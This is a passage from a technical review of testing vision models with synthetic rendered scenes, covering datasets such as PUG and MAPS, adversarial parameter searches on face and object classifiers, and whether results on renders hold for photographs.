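| Camera yaw | 37.5 | 56.0 | 43.4 | 52.3 |
| Camera pitch | 34.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 39.8 |
| Camera roll | 31.7 | 41.8 | 29.4 | 35.7 |
| Object yaw | 38.0 | 56.9 | 45.1 | 51.8 |
| Object pitch | 21.8 | 35.3 | 26.7 | 29.0 |
| Object roll | 20.5 | 34.2 | 25.6 | 26.4 |
| Size | 33.0 | 52.9 | 39.7 | 50.6 |
| Texture | 28.5 | 40.1 | 31.1 | 41.1 |
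| Light | 4.1 | 19.1 | 14.1 | 4.3 |
| Background | 26.6 | 42.0 | 32.8 | 33.0 |

ViT-Base is slightly better than Swin on photographs but 10 to 20 points worse on every factor. CLIP is the weakest of the four on photographs but comes second to Swin, or close to it, on most factors. The researchers conclude that ImageNet accuracy doesn't predict robustness, having found no statistically significant correlation between the two for any factor.

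However, the lack of significance is weak evidence. The published p-values are consistent with a test on nine models, where a correlation must be above about 0.67 to reach the usual 5% level. The correlations were 0.61 for camera roll and 0.53 for both camera pitch and light. They were close to zero for object size and texture, so the conclusion is safer for those two factors.

The scores are also average accuracies, not drops from a baseline. A model that recognises these 3D objects poorly in every condition scores low on all factors, even if changing them has no effect on its accuracy. Swin outscores ViT-Base on every factor, but this could mostly be because it recognises the objects better in general. Between size and texture, accuracy falls further for Swin, from 52.9% to 40.1%, than for ViT-Base, from 33.0% to 28.5%. By that comparison, unfamiliar textures hurt Swin more. A fairer score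 would include only objects that the model recognises in the baseline scene.

### Coloured lights in an opera house

The scores for light are by far the lowest. In the main comparison, they range from 3.3% for one version of CLIP to 19.1% for Swin. The researchers don't explain this, but the factor values in their appendix suggest two likely causes.

One is the colour of the lights, which the main text describes as seven intensities but the appendix lists as seven colours: white, blue, green, red, cyan, magenta and yellow. Under a pure red light an object can reflect only red, so a yellow banana and a white mug both look red, and a green pepper looks nearly black. A model that recognised every object under white light and none under the coloured lights would score one in seven, or 14.3%, and only Swin scores higher.

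The other is the background. The researchers placed the objects on a salt flat, the plainest of the 64 backgrounds, when they varied pose, size and texture, but in an opera house when they varied the light. The light score therefore combines a change of light with a change of place and shouldn't be compared directly with the others. The 64 backgrounds also include the opera house under the default light, so comparing that image of each object with its seven coloured versions would isolate the effect of the light.

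### Captions with swapped words

PUG: SPAR tests models that match images with captions. Its 43,560 images show one or two of 32 animals on 10 backgrounds, with pairs placed side by side or one above the other. Some animals have colours or materials that real animals don't. The researchers designed it because they found existing tests unreliable. In the ARO benchmark, for instance, a model can correctly choose between the captions "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse" without using the image.

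PUG: SPAR begins with easy captions and adds one requirement at a time, which shows where a model starts to fail. The scores below are for a large version of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. The background is always the salt flat, so clutter can't cause a failure.

| What the caption has to get right | Accuracy |
|---|---:|
| One animal | 94.5% |
| One animal, and whether it is on the left or right | 51.6% |
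| Two animals | 81.0% |
| Two animals, and which is on the left | 42.1% |
| A blue and a red animal, without their colours | 51.6% |
| A blue and a red animal, and which is which colour | 29.8% |

Accuracy falls to roughly half whenever the caption has to include a position or assign the colours, as it would if the model identified the animals and then guessed the rest.

A direct test confirms this for left and right. The models had to choose between the correct caption and one with the position or the textures swapped, so guessing would score 50%. With one animal on the left or right, ten models scored between 46.7% and 52.0%. For two animals and for textures, most scores were between 50% and 57%. The researchers conclude that none of the models really understands simple positions or colours.

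This is slightly too strong for vertical position, since one model chose correctly between "top" and "bottom" in 66.9% of cases. The percentages are consistent with 640 images per test, which gives a standard error of about 2 points, so this result is very unlikely to be chance. Photographs may explain why vertical and horizontal position differ, because birds are usually above the ground but animals are not usually on one particular side.

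The fourth set, PUG: AR4T, contains about 250,000 captioned images for further training. Training CLIP on it raised the average score on ARO from 57.3% to 65.4%, but accuracy at telling left from right in PUG: SPAR stayed at chance.

All these models date from 2023 or earlier. In *UniBench*, a larger comparison, Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 60 models on more than 50 benchmarks of abilities such as counting and spatial awareness. Their subtitle, *Visual Reasoning Requires Rethinking Vision-Language Beyond Scaling*, suggests that they don't expect larger models alone to solve the problem.

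### Unseen combinations in later models

Other researchers have since used PUG images to train models and test them on combinations missing from the training data. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, used images with 32 animals and 10 backgrounds, the same numbers as in PUG: SPAR. They withheld certain pairings of animal and background, of animal and texture, or of two animals, but every animal, background and texture still appeared in training in other pairings. They counted an answer as correct only if all the labels for an image were right.

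Three kinds of small vision transformer, all trained from scratch, labelled the familiar combinations almost perfectly. Their accuracy on the new ones depended on what was combined:

| Unseen pairing | Accuracy of the three models |
|---|---:|
| Animal and background | 0.002%, 0.008% and 7.9% |
| Animal and texture | 53%, 65% and 56% |
| Two animals | 98%, 96% and 99.9% |

Brady and colleagues attribute the result in the last row to the layout of the images. The two animals never overlap, so each looks the same whatever stands next to it. The failure with backgrounds is consistent with the explanation suggested above for the ResNet-50. If the training data pair a place with only some animals, a network can learn the pairing instead of learning the animal and the place separately. The ResNet-50's 80% is not comparable because that network had to name only the animal.

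Pretraining on large collections of images improved the results, especially for backgrounds. A method that needs no extra data also improved them. It trains a second network, a decoder, to draw an image from a list of its parts, and interprets a new image by searching for the parts from which the decoder would redraw it. The decoder can also draw unseen pairings of animal and background to use as training images. Neither step gives tuning curves for units, but the results show that a network's response to an animal can depend heavily on the backgrounds that animal appeared against during training.

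### Tuning curves from PUG: Animals

PUG: Animals is the most useful of the four sets for studying single units because its grid is complete. The experimenter runs all 215,040 images through a model once and stores the activations, which take up less than a gigabyte for a layer with 768 units. The experimenter can then calculate the variance shares and marginal responses described earlier using simple averages.

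Suppose the photographs that most excite a unit show penguins. The experiment could go as follows:

1. For each of the 70 animals, average the unit's response over the 3,072 images that show it. If the name "penguin" is right, the penguin should stand out.
2. Average again for each combination of animal and texture. This gives 280 values, each from 768 images. A unit that responds to black and white plumage should lose its response when the penguin is covered in grass, while a unit that responds to the outline should keep it.
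3. Compare the penguin's response across the 64 backgrounds. If it is high only in snow and on the beach, the unit needs the place as well as the animal.
4. Do the same for sizes and camera angles.

The last step gives only rough results, since three sizes and four angles are too few for a proper curve. PUG: ImageNet has more values but only one baseline for most factors. Its yaw angles are 0°, 45°, 135°, 180°, 225° and 270°, without 90° and 315°. If an object faces the camera at 0°, the set contains only one of its two profiles, so it couldn't be used to test the name "left-facing dog head". Neither set includes a dog, and the nearest animal is a wolf.

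In the PUG: SPAR images that show two animals, the blue or grass-covered one is always on the left. An experimenter who used only these images couldn't tell whether a unit responds to blue things or to things on the left.

The later studies of PUG images discussed here also measure accuracies or whole embeddings. Uselis and colleagues come closest to analyzing units. They test whether embeddings are sums of separate parts, using the same averages but combining all the units into one score.

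### Newer sets on the same plan

Two later projects tried to remove PUG's restrictions. Gutbier wrote an open-source plugin for Unreal and rendered all 86,016 combinations of 28 objects, 8 backgrounds, 6 materials, 8 camera positions, 4 light colours and fog on or off. The coloured lights appear on every background, not only in an opera house as in PUG. The classifiers were all trained on ImageNet, and the best reached 37.5% accuracy. Changing the material moved accuracy by up to 24 points, and changing the viewpoint moved it by over 30. Fog improved recognition, presumably because it hid distracting backgrounds. The objects come from only seven classes, so these numbers may not hold for other classes.

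*MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) describes PUG: ImageNet as the closest predecessor of its own dataset. MAPS provides 2,618 objects from 560 ImageNet classes and a program that renders them in Blender on request, instead of a fixed set of images. Nine factors vary continuously: the camera's distance, roll and two angles, the light's power and two angles, and the hue and saturation of a plain background.

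Their design is neither one-factor-at-a-time nor full factorial. For each object they rendered 5,000 images with a Latin hypercube, which divides the range of every factor into equal slices and uses each slice once, in random combinations. They then fitted a regression that predicts how clearly a model gets the class right:

y = (score of the correct class) − (highest score of any other class)

A positive y means a correct answer. Across 20 ImageNet-trained classifiers, y depended most on camera distance. Roll, elevation and background saturation also mattered, while the light's power and direction mattered less. This supports the suspicion that the low scores for lighting in PUG: ImageNet come from the colours or the opera house, because MAPS doesn't change the light's colour or the type of background. The large effect of distance partly reflects its range. The camera is between 1 and 8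 units away, so an object's apparent width varies roughly eightfold, compared with about threefold in PUG: ImageNet.

Models with equal accuracy can still depend on different factors. ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet, two older convolutional networks, are equally accurate on both ImageNet and MAPS, but they differ clearly in how much background saturation and light power affect them.

Galella and colleagues suggest fitting the same regression to a model's internal activations. For a single unit, its response r(θ) would replace y. Linear terms alone would be misleading, because a unit that responds most at a middle elevation, and equally little from above and below, would have a linear coefficient near zero, as if it were invariant to elevation. Adding squared terms fixes this, and adding products of two factors captures some of the interactions. Galella and colleagues' published results cover the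 classifiers' output and the overall geometry of some layers. MAPS also doesn't vary texture, so the test with the grass-covered penguin still needs PUG: Animals.

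## Searching scene parameters for a model's failures

The accuracies reported for PUG and MAPS are averages over many scenes, but someone about to rely on a model may care more about the worst scene. Let L(θ) be the model's loss on the render of scene θ, a number that is high when the answer is wrong. A benchmark estimates the average of L, whereas a search looks for a θ that maximizes L, or at least makes it large enough for the model to fail.

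A full factorial grid can answer both questions when there are only two or three parameters. A face simulator described below has 62, and trying just two values of each would take 2⁶² images. Most search methods instead render a few scenes, measure the loss and use the results to choose the next scenes.

### A mug with coffee, water or milk

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for finding the conditions under which a vision model fails. The user supplies 3D objects and surroundings and lists the changes that the model should be robust to, such as rotation, zoom or a new background. A search policy, which can be a plain grid or a user-written program, then chooses the scenes. Blender renders them, and the tool records the model's predictions. In all the case studies, the model is a ResNet-18 that correctly classifies 69.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs.

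The tool also records which point of the object's surface each pixel shows. This let the researchers average accuracy over all renders in which a given point is visible and colour the object's surface by the result. For a coffee mug, accuracy was lower when the inside was visible.

They suspected the mug's contents, because mugs in ImageNet photographs usually have coffee in them. To test this, they wrote a function that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mixtures from viewpoints that show the inside of the mug. The classifier's prediction stayed the same across all the liquids in only 20.7% of these viewpoints. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, and adding water or milk shifted its predictions towards labels such as "bucket", "cup" and "pill bottle". One researcher went from the hypothesis to this result in less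 than a day.

The experiment shows that the mug's contents affect the prediction, but it's less clear that coffee matters because it's a familiar context. Coffee is also darker than milk and hides more of the mug's inside than water does. Rendering the mug with black paint in it, or with a flat brown lid, would help separate these explanations.

The 20.7% figure also depends on how many mixtures the researchers tried, since each one is another chance for the prediction to change. Many of the changes may have been from one wrong label to another, rather than from right to wrong. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the ResNet-18 recognised this mug in only 13.4% of renders, compared with 42% of ImageNet's mug photographs.

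When Leclerc and colleagues placed a mug in 408 surroundings, the model's accuracy was highest in open landscapes and lowest indoors and in cities, even though mugs are more common there. They attribute this to clutter, because accuracy was lower for backgrounds with more edges.

In another study, the same researchers replaced the surfaces of objects such as a teapot and a hammer with seven animal skins, including zebra and crocodile. Among images that the classifier had got right with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90 to 95%. Accuracy could only fall from that starting point, but this alone doesn't explain such a large drop. The predictions also matched the animal skin more often than the object.

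Using the tool to vary several factors together revealed an interaction between zoom and background. The classifier generally recognised an orange well at a zoom factor of two, but the same zoom made it fail in one sunlit mountain scene.

Leclerc and colleagues say they mainly study average robustness and leave the search for worst cases to policies that users write. Each render with detailed surroundings took about 15 seconds, so a policy that needs fewer images would save a lot of time. They also recreated some scenes in a real room, and the results mostly matched.

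### A search that learns from its failures

*Simulated Adversarial Testing of Face Recognition Models* (Ruiz, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2021) develops such a policy for networks that test whether two pictures show the same person. These networks compute an embedding of each picture and accept the pair as a match if the cosine between the embeddings is above a threshold, 0.298 for the main network. Ruiz and colleagues rendered both pictures from the same synthetic person, usually one from the front and one from the side, so any pair the network rejects is a failure.

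The heads come from FLAME, a 3D model built from 3,800 scans of people. It describes a head shape as an average head plus a weighted sum of components. The first two components roughly control the height and width of the face. Other settings control the expression, jaw, neck and eyes. Another model supplies the skin in a similar way, and PyTorch3D renders the result.

The policy is a Gaussian distribution over the scene parameters, with mean μ and a fixed variance σ² of 0.05 for each parameter. The search learns only μ:

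1. Draw K scenes θ₁, …, θ_K from the Gaussian.
2. Render a pair of pictures for each scene, run the network and calculate the loss.
3. If any loss is above the failure threshold, stop and report that scene.
4. Otherwise, give each scene a reward R_k that rises with its loss, and move μ towards the scenes with the higher rewards.

Step 4 uses REINFORCE, a standard rule from reinforcement learning. For a Gaussian with a fixed variance, it becomes

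μ ← μ + η × average of (R_k − β)(θ_k − μ) / σ²

where β is a baseline reward and η sets the size of the step. Suppose there is one parameter, μ is 0 and the baseline is 0.5. A scene at 0.2 earns a reward of 0.6 and a scene at −0.2 earns 0.4. Both contribute +0.4 to the average, the first because it did better than the baseline and the second because it did worse on the other side. The mean therefore moves up. The rule needs only the losses, so it also works with renderers that give no gradients. (Ruiz and colleagues define the reward as the negative of the loss, which must be a slip, because the search would then move towards faces that the network recognises easily.)

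They first varied 15 shape and 15 texture parameters. The network correctly matched 99 of 100 random faces, but the search found a failure in 64 of 100 runs of up to 200 iterations. They then tested four networks with 30 shape and 30 texture parameters, plus the head's left-right and up-down angles. All four score about 99% on LFW, a benchmark of real photographs. ArcFace and CosFace in the table are two ways of training such networks, and random optimisation is a simpler search that tries random changes.

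| Network | Failures in 1,000 uniform random faces | Failures in 1,000 Gaussian random faces | Successful runs out of 100: random optimisation | Successful runs out of 100: learned policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50, ArcFace | 1 | 7 | 7 | 51 |
| ResNet50, CosFace | 1 | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| SE-ResNet50, ArcFace | 2 | 23 | 27 | 66 |
| MobileNet, ArcFace | 0 | 2 | 4 | 42 |

Ruiz and colleagues report these results as accuracies, such as 99.9% for uniform random faces and 49% for the learned policy. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is calculated per face and the second per run. For the ResNet50 with ArcFace, the policy found its 51 failures in 12,587 iterations, a rate of about 0.4%, compared with 0.1% for uniform random faces. The policy was therefore about four times as efficient, but this ratio depends on a single failure among the random faces.

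Gaussian random sampling found failures in 0.7% of faces, a higher rate than the learned policy's per iteration. It may have tested more extreme faces, because its spread was so wide that about a third of the values for each parameter would fall outside the permitted range unless the program clipped them. Comparing the learned policy with random optimisation is fairer, since both are measured per run, and the learned policy succeeded between two and eleven times as often.

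The failures also suggest what confuses the networks. Many of the faces had a long nose, a tucked-in jaw, very pale or dark skin, or different left and right halves. For one network, the failures were spread widely over the first two shape components but rarely had average values of the third and fourth. The fourth component tucks in the jaw, which is hard to see from the front but obvious in profile, so the two pictures look less like the same person.

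### Networks trained without one profile

To check that renders can reveal a weakness that comes from real photographs, Ruiz and colleagues created such a weakness. They removed the faces turned far to one side from a training set of about 491,000 photographs and trained a network on the rest. They trained another network on the original set without the faces turned far to the other side. Each network's training set was about 10% smaller than the original.

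They then rendered 25 synthetic people at angles from one full profile (−1) to the other (+1) and compared each picture with a frontal one. The table shows how much lower the cosine was than in a network trained on all the photographs.

| Faces missing from training | Yaw −1 | Yaw 0 | Yaw +1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Turned to the negative side | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Turned to the positive side | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 |

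Both networks lost the most on the side missing from their training photographs, so the renders revealed the weakness. But the first network also lost 0.10 on the side it had seen. Ruiz and colleagues attribute the general losses to the smaller training sets, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the second network's training set was also smaller and it lost only 0.01 on the side it had seen. Training several networks for each condition would show whether the difference is due to chance.

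The check is good evidence for using this simulator to study head pose. However, it in effect measures a tuning curve of the network's output and doesn't involve the search. It gives less reason to trust the failures that come from unusual jaws or skin. Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that these failures are hard to verify, because it's almost impossible to find a real face that closely matches a given synthetic one.

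### From one failure to a region

A failure could be an isolated point that disappears when any parameter changes slightly, or it could be part of a larger region of failures. To find out which, Ruiz and colleagues adapted flood fill, the method behind the paint bucket in drawing programs. They lay a grid around a failing scene and test its neighbours, the scenes one step up or down in each parameter. If a neighbour also fails, they add it to the region and put its own neighbours on the list of scenes to test. The procedure ends when the list is empty, so it renders only the region and its border.

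They tried this with two parameters, the first shape component and the first texture component. Only one of the four networks, the ResNet50 with ArcFace, had a region of failure. They plot this region but don't state its size. MobileNet was the most robust of the four in this test, although the search over 62 parameters made it fail in 42 of 100 runs.

The direct evidence that failures form regions therefore comes from one region in one network and covers only two of the 62 parameters. Flood fill also becomes impractical in higher dimensions. With 62 parameters, every failing scene has 124 neighbours, and even a region two grid points wide in each dimension would contain 2⁶² scenes.

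### Buses upside down

The pose of a rigid object has only six parameters, three for position and three for rotation, so random sampling works better than it does for faces. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered random poses of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a traffic light. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, recognised the objects in 83% of ordinary views, but it recognised the median object in only 3.09% of its random poses.

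The 3.09% figure depends heavily on the range of poses sampled. The object could be far from the camera, and most of the correctly classified renders showed it close up, so some of the failures are due to the object appearing small rather than to a strange angle. The sampling also makes an upside-down bus as common as an upright one, so the figure doesn't estimate how often the classifier would fail on a road.

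Alcorn and colleagues then took poses that the classifier had recognised and changed one parameter at a time. The median smallest rotation that made it fail was about 8° for pitch, 9° for roll and 10° for yaw. A sideways shift of two pixels could also make it fail. But the starting poses were random, and the classifier may have barely recognised many of them. It would probably tolerate larger changes from an ordinary front view.

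They also compared ways of steering the search towards a particular wrong label. Random search reached the label in a median of 78% of trials. Gradient descent reached it in 92% when the researchers estimated the gradient by finite differences:

gradient ≈ (L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)) / h

Here w is one pose parameter and h is a small step. Each estimate requires two renders per parameter. Searching with gradients from a differentiable renderer reached the label in only 32% of trials. The comparison is rough because that renderer's images were of lower quality, but the researchers also found its gradients surprisingly noisy. A differentiable renderer is therefore not always the best choice for a search with few parameters.

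AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses on which Inception-v3 had confidently failed, but it also misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so this result is little evidence of a shared weakness. The matching errors of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 are better evidence, because the two networks gave the same wrong label in 27.7% of cases, far above chance with 1,000 labels. Accuracy under bright, medium and dark lighting differed by a median of at most 2.29 points, but accuracy was near 3% and couldn't have fallen much further, so the small difference doesn't show that lighting is unimportant.

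Retraining AlexNet on failing poses reduced its error on the same 30 objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven new objects was still 89.2%. The network had mostly learned to recognise the original 30 objects from all angles, which didn't teach it to recognise other objects from unusual angles.

### Unusual poses in newer models

Larger training sets helped. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) found that very large networks trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images were "quite robust to unusual poses". The best of them, a version of EfficientNet, failed on 14.5% of random rotations. This rate isn't directly comparable with Inception-v3's 97% failure rate, because Alcorn and colleagues also varied position and distance.

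In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used EfficientNet to choose difficult images. They rendered 51 objects, each upright and in 180 random rotations. For every object, they kept one rotated view that EfficientNet recognised and, if there was one, a view it got wrong. People and other models then chose between two names for each image, so guessing would score 50%.

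| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---:|---:|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

The choice of images puts networks at a disadvantage, because a network had misclassified nearly half the rotated views. But even on the rotated views that EfficientNet recognised, the five vision networks averaged only 80%. People were almost perfect on both kinds of view when they had enough time. With 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the networks but made mistakes on different images.

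The models in this test are now at least two years old, and Gemini 1.5 Pro already came close to human accuracy. Later studies mostly test other abilities. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (2025) tested whether the activations of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 can be used to distinguish a rotated object from its mirror image, and found that the task gets harder as the rotation becomes more complex. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) showed GPT-5.2 two images of an object, before and after a 15° turn, and the model named the direction correctly in only one condition. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored from 35% to 98% on questions about objects on a turntable, depending on the question.

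A model may recognise an upside-down bus without being able to tell how far it is rotated, so these results don't show how well the newer models recognise objects in unusual poses. There is some evidence that rotating a whole photograph still causes problems. In an example from *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), Gemma-3 correctly described an upright portrait of a herder with horses, but after the image was rotated, it described a man hanging upside down over water with ducks. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested five models that reconstruct 3D scenes from several photographs. A few sideways or upside-down photographs made all five worse at estimating the camera positions, and the models' confidence did not reliably indicate these errors.

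### Failures within the training range

ImageNet classifiers fail on upside-down buses, possibly because people rarely photograph buses that way. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, tested whether failures remain when the training images cover all camera positions evenly. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories, drawing the camera and light parameters at random from fixed ranges. They then trained networks on these images and searched the same ranges for failures. A scene has up to 54 parameters, with 10 for the camera and 11 for each of up to four lights.

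Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a scene that the network classifies correctly and looks for a failure nearby. It uses an evolution strategy, which tries a batch of small random changes, keeps those that bring the network closest to failing and uses them to choose the next batch. Unlike the policy for faces, it also adapts how widely it spreads its samples in each direction. In the table, accuracy is measured on new random scenes with objects from the training set. The other columns give the share of correctly classified scenes for which the search found a failure nearby and, in brackets, the average change as a percentage of the parameters' range.

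| Network | Accuracy | Failure found by moving the camera | Failure found by changing the light |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% (2.32) | 40% (7.03) |
| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% (2.22) | 25% (6.72) |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% (1.79) | 36% (5.36) |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% (1.83) | 42% (6.52) |
| DeIT, distilled | 64% | 86% (1.22) | 55% (4.49) |
| DeIT | 63% | 85% (1.27) | 51% (4.54) |
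| ViT | 58% | 85% (1.34) | 65% (4.63) |

Very small camera movements are often enough to make the networks fail, even though they were trained on the whole range of camera poses. Unfamiliar poses therefore can't be the only cause.

Madan and colleagues describe the problem as far worse for transformers, the last three networks in the table. But the camera results follow the order of accuracy almost exactly, so the transformers may have failed more often because they had learned these images less well, not because of their design. Even the best network misclassified 18% of random scenes, so the search didn't have to find anything rare.

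The researchers plotted the misclassified scenes by camera position, direction and tilt and found no clear pattern, whereas Inception-v3's correct answers in the pose experiments clustered around certain angles. A plausible explanation is that a network trained on photographs does best at the angles photographers use, while one trained evenly across viewpoints doesn't do better at particular angles.

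Madan and colleagues prefer a more general theory, in which most scenes with many parameters lie close to a boundary between two classes, so a slightly misplaced boundary puts errors near almost every scene. Their clearest evidence comes from a simpler task with two blocks of random numbers. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had failures near every correctly classified point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions required almost 100 times as many training points. They couldn't plot the boundaries for the rendered objects, so the evidence there is less direct.

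### How common a failure is

A successful search proves that at least one scene in the simulator makes the model fail. Estimating how often the model fails requires random samples. MobileNet made no errors on 1,000 uniform random faces, which puts its failure rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, yet the learned policy made it fail in 42 of 100 runs. These results are compatible because the policy can find failures that make up a tiny share of all scenes.

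Even a failure rate estimated from random sampling applies only to the simulator's own mix of scenes. Uniform sampling, like a full factorial grid, makes extreme parameter values as common as average ones, so the estimate doesn't give the failure rate in real use.

An unsuccessful search proves even less. Ruiz and colleagues report that most of their unsuccessful runs got stuck at the edge of the permitted range. A different starting point or search method might have found a failure.

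### Scenes that contradict a unit's description

The searches described above use only a model's final answer, so they don't show which units cause a failure. CMA-Search would help identify them, because it yields pairs of nearly identical scenes, one that the network gets right and one that it gets wrong. An experimenter could record every unit's response to both scenes and list the units that change most. Some of these changes will be effects of the failure rather than causes. To test a unit, the experimenter could rerun the failing scene with that unit set to its value from the scene the network gets right, and check whether the network now answers correctly.

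The same methods could also test a unit's description. None of the studies above does this, so what follows is an inference from their methods. Take the name "left-facing dog head" again, and let D be the set of scenes in which a dog's head faces left and is clearly visible. As before, r(θ) is the unit's response. The experimenter would run two searches:

| Scenes searched | Goal | What a success would mean |
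|---|---|---|
| Outside D | Make r(θ) as high as possible | Something other than a left-facing dog head excites the unit |
| Inside D | Make r(θ) as low as possible | Some left-facing dog heads don't excite the unit |

The policy for faces would need only a new reward, r(θ) for the search outside D and −r(θ) for the search inside it. Leclerc and colleagues' tool accepts custom measures and search policies, so it could also run both searches. Elumalai and colleagues' shape optimisation is the closest to these searches, but it searches for whatever excites a unit and doesn't test a description.

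The definition of D would have to set a minimum size and brightness for the head, or the search inside D would simply turn off the lamp. The experimenter should also use the unit's value before it is cut off at zero, because REINFORCE can't learn from a batch in which every response is zero. Someone would also have to look at the results of the search outside D, because a pile of cushions may look just like a dog's head from one camera position, and a strong response to it would hardly be evidence against the unit's name.

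After finding a contradiction, the experimenter could use flood fill to vary two or three parameters around it. If the unit stays silent only when the lamp is behind the head, the description needs a small correction. Random scenes from D would show how often the description fails. A description that holds in 999 of 1,000 of them is still useful, even if a search can reliably find the exception.

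Unlike a tuning curve, the search outside D could go through thousands of objects and find one that excites the unit even though no one had suspected it would. But it could find only objects in the collection, in arrangements that the scene parameters allow.

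## Whether findings on renders hold for photographs

Rendered images differ systematically from photographs. Their surfaces and lighting are often simpler than real ones, and they usually lack the small colour errors a real lens adds. This difference is called the domain gap, and it can change a model's responses even when the scene is the same. A unit that seems to detect left-facing dog heads may be responding partly to the smooth, plastic look of the mesh, so its tuning curve may not describe how it responds to photographs of dogs.

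### Levels and effects

The objection combines two claims that need separate tests. One is that the unit's response has a different level, so that it responds more or less strongly to a render than to a photograph of the same scene. The other is that changing a factor has a different effect, so that the curve has a different shape or height. For a scene θ, the difference between the two responses splits into

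r_photo(θ) − r_render(θ) = d + e(θ)

where d is the average difference over all scenes and e(θ) is the part that varies with the scene. A level gap shows up in d. An effect gap shows up in the variance of e, which we can divide by the variance of r_photo to get a score E. Suppose the unit responds 6, 3 and 0 to renders of a dog's head facing left, forward and right. Here are three possible results for photographs of the same dog:

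| Response to photographs (left, front, right) | d | E | What differs |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 10, 7, 4 | 4 | 0 | Only the level |
| 12, 6, 0 | 3 | 0.25 | The level and the height of the curve |
| 0, 3, 6 | 0 | 4 | The preferred direction |

The name "left-facing dog head" still fits the unit under the first two results but not the third, even though the average response in the third is exactly right. Comparing average responses to renders and photographs is therefore a poor test of whether a tuning curve measured on renders holds for photographs.

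A level gap can still hide a curve if the network replaces negative values with zero. If the values before this step are 4, 1 and −2 for photographs and 5 lower for renders, the unit doesn't respond to any of the renders. A clear peak on renders is therefore better evidence than a flat curve. Level gaps are also common with very plain stimuli. In AlexNet's later layers, the units that Pospisil and colleagues studied responded several times more strongly to the best photograph than to the best white shape.

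### The same scenes in a real room

The most direct test is to build the rendered scene and photograph it. Leclerc and colleagues did this in a studio room they had modeled in 3D, copying its geometry and materials from reference pictures. They lit the model with a panoramic image that records the light arriving from every direction. Some objects came from a standard collection with matching 3D models. Others came from a shop, and the researchers scanned these and adjusted their surfaces by hand, because scanning doesn't capture how metallic or reflective an object is.

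They rendered each object in many positions and orientations and picked ten scenes, five that the ResNet-18 classified correctly and five that it got wrong. They then placed the real object in the room, aligning it with the help of a phone app that laid the render over the camera view. In 85% of cases, the classifier was either right on both the photograph and the render or wrong on both.

If the classifier's results on renders and photographs were unrelated, they would agree 50% of the time however well it did on photographs, because half the chosen renders were successes and half were failures. Agreement would also be 50% if the classifier failed on every photograph. The 85% agreement is evidence that moving and turning an object has similar effects in both kinds of image, and that overall accuracy doesn't differ enough between them to hide these effects. Someone searching for failures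 most needs to know how many of the rendered failures were also failures in the room. At least 70% were, because 85% overall agreement means 70% agreement on the failures even if all the successes agreed.

Agreement was higher for objects with simple materials, such as the bowl, mug and sandal, than for the metallic hammer and drill. The researchers suggest that more precise surface settings might help, but say confirming this would take a larger study. Each object had ten photographs, so a single photograph changes its score by ten points.

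Some of the disagreement may come from imperfect alignment rather than the render's appearance. Alcorn and colleagues found that rotations of about 10° were often enough to make a classifier fail. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) pairs simulated driving scenes with real camera frames and scores how much a detector's outputs differ between the two images. These scores also combine errors in geometry with differences in appearance.

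The experiment covers one classifier and one carefully modelled room, so it is weak evidence about renders of a grey mesh on a plain background. It also records only whether the classifier's final answer was right, and a unit's tuning curve could change considerably without changing that answer.

### Variance shares for photographed objects

Aubry and Russell checked their decomposition on ETH-80, a set of photographs of ten objects in each of eight categories. Every object appears from the same 41 views, so the set is a full factorial design with two factors. The table compares AlexNet's shares for these photographs with those for rendered objects.

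| Images | Part of the variance | pool5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Photographs | Rotation | 35.4% | 30.2% | 29.5% |
| | Style | 21.6% | 27.7% | 30.5% |
| | Residual | 43.0% | 42.0% | 40.0% |
| Renders | Viewpoint | 26.4% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| | Style | 28.2% | 40.3% | 49.4% |
| | Residual | 45.0% | 40.3% | 35.0% |

The trends with depth go in the same direction for renders and photographs, but the changes are smaller for photographs. From pool5 to fc7, the ratio of viewpoint to style falls to about a third of its initial value for renders and to about three fifths for photographs.

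This doesn't show that renders exaggerate the trend, because the two experiments differ in more than the kind of image. The viewpoint share for renders averages experiments on rotation, position and size, while ETH-80 varies only rotation. The renders also include hundreds of objects in most categories, while ETH-80 has ten in each. Averaging over ten objects leaves about a tenth of the interaction in the rotation curve, which adds four or five points to the rotation share in every layer. If the ten objects in an ETH-80 category are more alike than the 1,261 rendered chairs, that alone will reduce the style share. To isolate the domain gap, an experimenter would have to scan the ETH-80 objects and render them from the same 41 views.

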